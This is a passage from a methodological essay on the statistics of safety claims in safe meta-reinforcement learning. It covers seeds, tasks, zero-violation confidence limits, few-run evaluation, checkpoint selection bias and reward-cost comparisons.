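They repeated the comparison on six simulated problems, training in one simulator and testing in another. Domain randomisation exceeded the budget in all six. In one, a navigation problem from Safety Gym, the robot's mass rose by at most 5 percent, its joint damping fell by at most 40 percent, and its motors changed slightly. They report results separately for each problem but average over the variants within it.

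A wider range of training tasks may still not cover the test conditions. For the simulated race car, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but domain randomisation still failed. The training simulator left out the forces between tyres and ground, so no throttle setting could make the car skid. For the real car, they also tried a stricter cost budget in training. Even with a budget of zero, the real cost exceeded the limit, partly because the algorithm failed to reach zero cost in simulation.

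These experiments measure the effect of one reporting choice, the use of simulated costs, which would have made the domain-randomised policies look safe. Zhang and colleagues come close to measuring another, the choice between test tasks inside and outside the training range. For the remaining choices, such as reporting an average instead of separate tasks, or only the adapted policy instead of all rounds, the effect under shift is derived and not measured, because none of these four experiments compares the alternatives on the same data. The pole experiment would be a good place to start comparing them, because its logs should contain every adaptation episode at six pole lengths. Someone could rank the methods by the last episode, all ten episodes, the average across pole lengths and the worst pole length, and see how often the ranking changes.

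## How much evidence a safety claim needs

Even when the test tasks match those in use, a safety result comes from a limited number of tasks, training runs and episodes, each of which adds uncertainty. Constraint costs vary between episodes because of chance events, even for the same agent in the same task. They also vary between tasks because some are harder, and between seeds because repeating meta-training with another seed produces a different agent. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a learning algorithm to a subspecies of rat and the agents it produces to individual animals. A company that deploys one trained agent mainly needs to know about that agent, whereas a researcher who calls a method safe is making a claim about agents that nobody has trained yet.

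More episodes can't make up for too few tasks or seeds. If m agents each run k episodes in the same n tasks, the variance of the overall mean cost is roughly

σ_task²/n + σ_seed²/m + σ_episode²/(nmk)

where each σ is the standard deviation from one source. (This assumes that a change of seed shifts the cost equally in every task.) Take invented values of 7 for tasks, 5 for seeds and 10 for episodes. With 30 tasks, three seeds and ten episodes, the standard error of the mean is about 3.2. Running 1,000 episodes instead of ten leaves it at about 3.2, while training 30 agents instead of three halves it to 1.6. An experimenter who treated all 900 episodes as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.44, about a seventh of the right value.

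### When no test task shows a violation

If an agent violates its constraint in a share p of all tasks, the probability that n independently drawn tasks include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true share were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring.

| Independent draws, none with a violation | 95 percent upper limit | Shortcut, 3/n |
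|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The shortcut comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for series of more than 30 patients, at a time when surgeons were reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths.

Ni and Kamgarpour sampled ten test tasks. Even if none of the ten shows a violation, violations could still occur in a quarter of the task family, unless some other argument rules them out. Such an argument exists for the starting policy in their grid, because they designed it for the hardest task. The same formula applies to seeds. If three trained agents are all safe, up to 63 percent of training runs could still produce an unsafe one.

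When no violations are observed, the estimated share and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the usual error bar has no width and does not reflect the remaining uncertainty. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) reviews medical work that recommends exact binomial intervals for this reason. The formula above is the binomial limit for a count of zero.

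A related problem arises when every observed cost is the same, because zero sample variance does not make the expected cost certain. Suppose an agent has a cost of 20 in each of 30 episodes, against a budget of 25. If 6 percent of the policy's episodes had a cost of 120 and the rest had a cost of 20, its expected cost would be 26, but it would still produce 30 episodes at 20 about 16 percent of the time. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind to prove that a valid confidence bound needs some width even when every observed cost is the same. In the example, if no episode can have a cost above 120, it takes 59 episodes at 20 to rule out an expected cost above 25 with 95 percent confidence. Without a known upper limit on the cost, no number of episodes is enough.

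Upper limits also allow fairer comparisons than raw counts. A method with no violations in 10 tasks has a limit of 26 percent, while a method with one violating task in 100 has a limit of about 4.7 percent, so the second method has the better evidence. The shortcut 3/n can't make this comparison, because it covers only counts of zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists this as a weakness and adds that the rule becomes too pessimistic when one combines several risks. For example, if an experimenter tests 25 tasks of each of four equally common types and finds no violations, the limit for each type is 11 percent. Averaging the four limits also gives 11 percent, but pooling the 100 tasks gives 3 percent for the family as a whole. The 11 percent limit is still the right one for a customer whose tasks are all of one type.

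All these limits assume independent draws. If 30 test tasks consist of five rooms with six goals in each, and the danger depends on the room, then the experimenter has only five independent draws, and the limit is 45 percent instead of 9.5. The limits also hold only for the distribution that the experimenter sampled. If violating tasks could be three times as frequent in deployment, a limit of 9.5 percent becomes 28.5 percent. There is no limit for kinds of task that the test distribution never produces.

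### Violations that are rare within a task

The calculation so far assumes that the experimenter can tell whether the agent violates its constraint in each test task. If the agent has a 1 percent chance of a violation in each episode, ten episodes will include one only about 10 percent of the time. The experimenter needs about 300 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05.

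These two kinds of rarity multiply. Suppose an agent is prone to crash in one task out of ten, and crashes in 1 percent of episodes of that task. A test with 30 tasks and ten episodes in each has a 25 percent chance of recording at least one crash. With 300 episodes per task, or 9,000 in total, the chance rises to 95 percent.

The extra episodes have to come from the phase that the safety claim covers. An experimenter can easily run an adapted policy for another 300 episodes, but these contain no information about round 0. To look for a rare violation in round 0, the experimenter has to reset the agent to its meta-policy and start again about 300 times, which is easy in simulation but often infeasible on a real robot. Researchers who can't do that many restarts could instead report a measure that changes before a violation occurs, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle in each episode.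 A robot that came within a centimetre of the wall in several of its ten episodes is probably not safe, even if it never touched the wall.

### A band of one standard deviation over three seeds

Many plots in this field, including those of Li and colleagues, show the mean over three seeds with a shaded band of one standard deviation. The band describes how much the three results differ, but readers often misread it as a range for the true mean.

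For three seeds with costs of 12, 18 and 24, the mean is 18 and the standard deviation is 6. The band runs from 12 to 24, just below a budget of 25. The 95 percent confidence interval for the mean is

18 ± 4.303 × 6/√3

or about 3 to 33. Patterson and colleagues give the multiplier 4.303 for three runs, compared with 2.262 for ten and 1.962 for a thousand. The interval is about two and a half times as wide as the band and includes costs well over the budget. With normally distributed results, a band of one standard deviation over three seeds contains the true mean about 77 percent of the time.

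The band is also a poor estimate of the spread. Under the same assumption, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the value calculated from three runs.

A safety claim often concerns individual agents. A confidence interval for the mean is unsuitable for such a claim because it shrinks towards zero width as runs accumulate, however much the agents differ. Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval instead, a range that contains a stated share of all agents with a stated confidence. A simple one-sided version uses the highest observed cost as its upper limit. With 59 runs, an experimenter can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of agents have a cost no higher than this limit. With three runs, the same confidence covers only 37 percent of agents.

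### Few-run evaluation and its advice for costs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed how unreliable results from a handful of runs can be. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark in which agents learn 26 video games from two to three hours of play per game. Most published results on the benchmark came from three or five runs, but the team trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game. They scored each run by its average return over 100 episodes after training. Then they repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 and recalculated the usual summary, the median score across games, to see how much it depended on luck.

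Agarwal and colleagues found that published median scores, which came from 5 to 20 runs, depended heavily on luck. They were often far too high or too low, and for one pair of algorithms the published order was probably wrong. The median of a small sample was also biased. For one algorithm, the median with 5 runs differed from the median with 100 runs by more than a third of the algorithm's improvement over a competitor. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that reliable medians needed 50 to 100 runs, more than most research groups could manage. They found similar problems on other benchmarks, where many algorithms presented as improvements had only a 50 to 70 percent chance of outperforming the algorithm they were compared with on a randomly chosen task.

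"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposes three methods for evaluating results from few runs: confidence intervals from resampling, plots of the whole distribution of scores, and the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. All three were designed for scores and need changes before they can be used for costs.

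The interquartile mean is the least suitable because it discards the quarter of results with the highest costs, which a safety test is meant to find. If 80 of 100 results have a cost of 10 and the other 20 have a cost of 100, the ordinary mean is 28, which exceeds a budget of 25, but the interquartile mean is 10. Patterson and colleagues raised a similar objection even for rewards. When they trained DQN, a standard algorithm, on small test problems, it sometimes failed catastrophically. In a problem with a cliff, a few agents learned to jump off it immediately in every episode. Dropping these agents as outliers would hide a real defect of the algorithm.

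Such failures are also easy to miss. On another problem, PuddleWorld, about 5 percent of runs went very badly, so ten runs would include none of these failures about 60 percent of the time, and three runs would include none 86 percent of the time. On PuddleWorld, about 20 runs were enough to show how much the results varied, and 30 were enough to estimate the mean well. Patterson and colleagues warn that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed.

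The distribution plot is easier to adapt to costs. Agarwal and colleagues plot the share of runs that score above each level. For costs, one can divide each cost by its task's budget and plot the share of results above each ratio. The curve's height at 1 is then the share of results over budget, and the curve to the right of 1 shows how large the violations are. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, with no credit for exceeding it. The equivalent for costs is the mean clipped excess.

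One resampling method for Atari results draws runs with replacement within each game, recalculates the summary many times and reports the range that contains 95 percent of the results. This treats the games as fixed, which is reasonable for a shared benchmark. In safe meta-reinforcement learning, the test tasks are usually a sample from a larger family, so the experimenter should resample the tasks as well. The experimenter should also keep all the results from one seed together when resampling. On Atari, each game has its own separately trained agents, but in meta-reinforcement learning a single meta-training run produces the agent for every test task. If that agent often violates constraints on one task, it may do so on all of them.

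Resampling has two limitations that matter for safety. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were too narrow with only three runs. Resampling also only reuses existing results, so if no run had a violation, every resampled set has zero violations and the interval runs from zero to zero. In that case, the binomial limit is the right method.

### The worst task over several seeds

In a plot of maximum costs, like Xu and Zhu's, averaging over seeds before taking the maximum can make an unsafe method appear to comply by a wide margin. For example, if the budget is 25, an agent trained with one seed might have costs of 30 and 10 in two tasks, while an agent trained with another seed has costs of 10 and 30. The maximum of the seed means is 20, but the mean of the seed maxima is 30. Averaging first never gives a higher number, because one agent's low cost in a task can offset another agent's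 high cost in the same task.

Taking the maximum first is more sensitive to noise and can produce a false alarm. For example, an agent might have an expected cost of 20 in each of 30 tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 per episode. If the experimenter averages ten episodes per task, the highest of the 30 averages will typically be about 26.5, which is over the budget even though the agent complies in every task. One solution is to use half the episodes to find the worst task and the other half to estimate its cost, which removes the upward bias.

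### Choosing the agent on the test tasks

If researchers choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the agent) by its results on the test tasks, those results make it look safer than it is, and the bias can be large.

Suppose every checkpoint violates the constraint in 10 percent of tasks. A single checkpoint then has a 35 percent chance of a clean result on ten test tasks. If an experimenter saves 20 checkpoints that fail independently of one another, at least one will almost certainly be clean. Real checkpoints tend to fail in similar tasks, so the effect is usually smaller. A clean result from a checkpoint chosen this way is weak evidence about its true violation rate, and the upper limit of 26 percent doesn't apply, because the formula is valid only if the experimenter chose the agent before seeing the results.

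An experimenter may lower the penalty weight until the average test cost is just under the budget, since this gives the highest reward within the budget. The average cost on new tasks from the same distribution will then exceed the budget roughly half the time, because the weight was tuned to noise in the test results.

Choosing which scores to report can change results by more than the differences that researchers want to measure. The published results for CURL, an algorithm in the Atari study, used maximum scores instead of final ones. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm, DER, the same way, its results were far above CURL's published ones, although CURL had seemed better.

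Patterson and colleagues describe the usual remedy. The experimenter first compares all the settings, then evaluates only the chosen one with new random seeds. For safe meta-reinforcement learning, the second stage also needs new tasks. The procedure's known weaknesses are that it discards the data from the first stage and may not select the best setting. The second weakness matters less for a safety claim, because a customer who wants to know whether the chosen agent is safe can accept that a slightly better setting may exist.

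### Comparing reward and cost

A robot that never moves will usually have no violations, so a low cost means little unless the reward is reported with it. HalfCheetah-Vel, which has a speed limit of 1.5 and target speeds between 0 and 3, illustrates this. The table below gives the reward as minus the gap between the runner's speed and its target, ignoring the effort penalty and the time it takes to change speed.

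| Behaviour | Average reward per step | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | −1.5 | none |
| Always run at 1.5 | −0.75 | none |
| Follow the target, but never exceed 1.5 | −0.375 | none |
| Always follow the target | 0 | in half the tasks |

Three of these behaviours are equally safe, and only the third requires the agent to identify its task. Plotting simple reference policies like these would show readers how much a method gains by adapting. The reward and the cost should also come from the same episodes. An agent could stand still in the early rounds and run in the later ones, so a paper that took cost from the early rounds and reward from the later ones would report the cost of standing still alongside the reward for running, a combination the agent never achieved.

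If two methods both meet the budget, the one with the higher reward is better under the CMDP's objective. If only one meets it, any extra reward the other earns may simply come from breaking the limit. Running each method with several budgets and plotting reward against measured cost is more informative than reporting a single pair of numbers, because readers can compare rewards at equal cost.

A budget that is too loose or too tight can make a comparison uninformative. With a budget of 25, an agent that ignores safety and has an average cost of 22 complies, and so will most methods designed to be safe. Including an unconstrained agent in the experiment reveals this problem. A budget so tight that only an inactive agent can meet it favors methods that do nothing.

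Ni and Kamgarpour's experiment starts every method from the same safe policy, so any later difference must come from how the methods adapt. But this setup doesn't measure how well each method finds a safe starting policy, which is a large part of what Xu and Zhu's method does. Running every method twice, once from the shared policy and once from its own, would measure both.

The choice of baselines also limits what a comparison can show. Li and colleagues left out three optimisation-based methods because they couldn't get them to perform well within the interaction budget, so their results support a claim of superiority only over the two PEARL variants. They reported the omission openly, which is better than plotting a badly tuned baseline. Publishing the failed runs with a list of the settings tried would be more useful still, because readers could then judge whether the methods need more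 data or only more tuning. Patterson and colleagues point out that a method can win merely because its designers tried more settings for it than for the baselines.

Small differences in violation counts also deserve some scepticism, because they can arise by chance. For example, method X might violate the constraint in three of ten tasks and method Y in none of the same ten. If the methods were equally safe, each of those three violations would be equally likely to come from either method, and all three would come from X one time in eight. If there were five tasks in which only one method violated the constraint, the chance that it was X every time would be about 3 percent.
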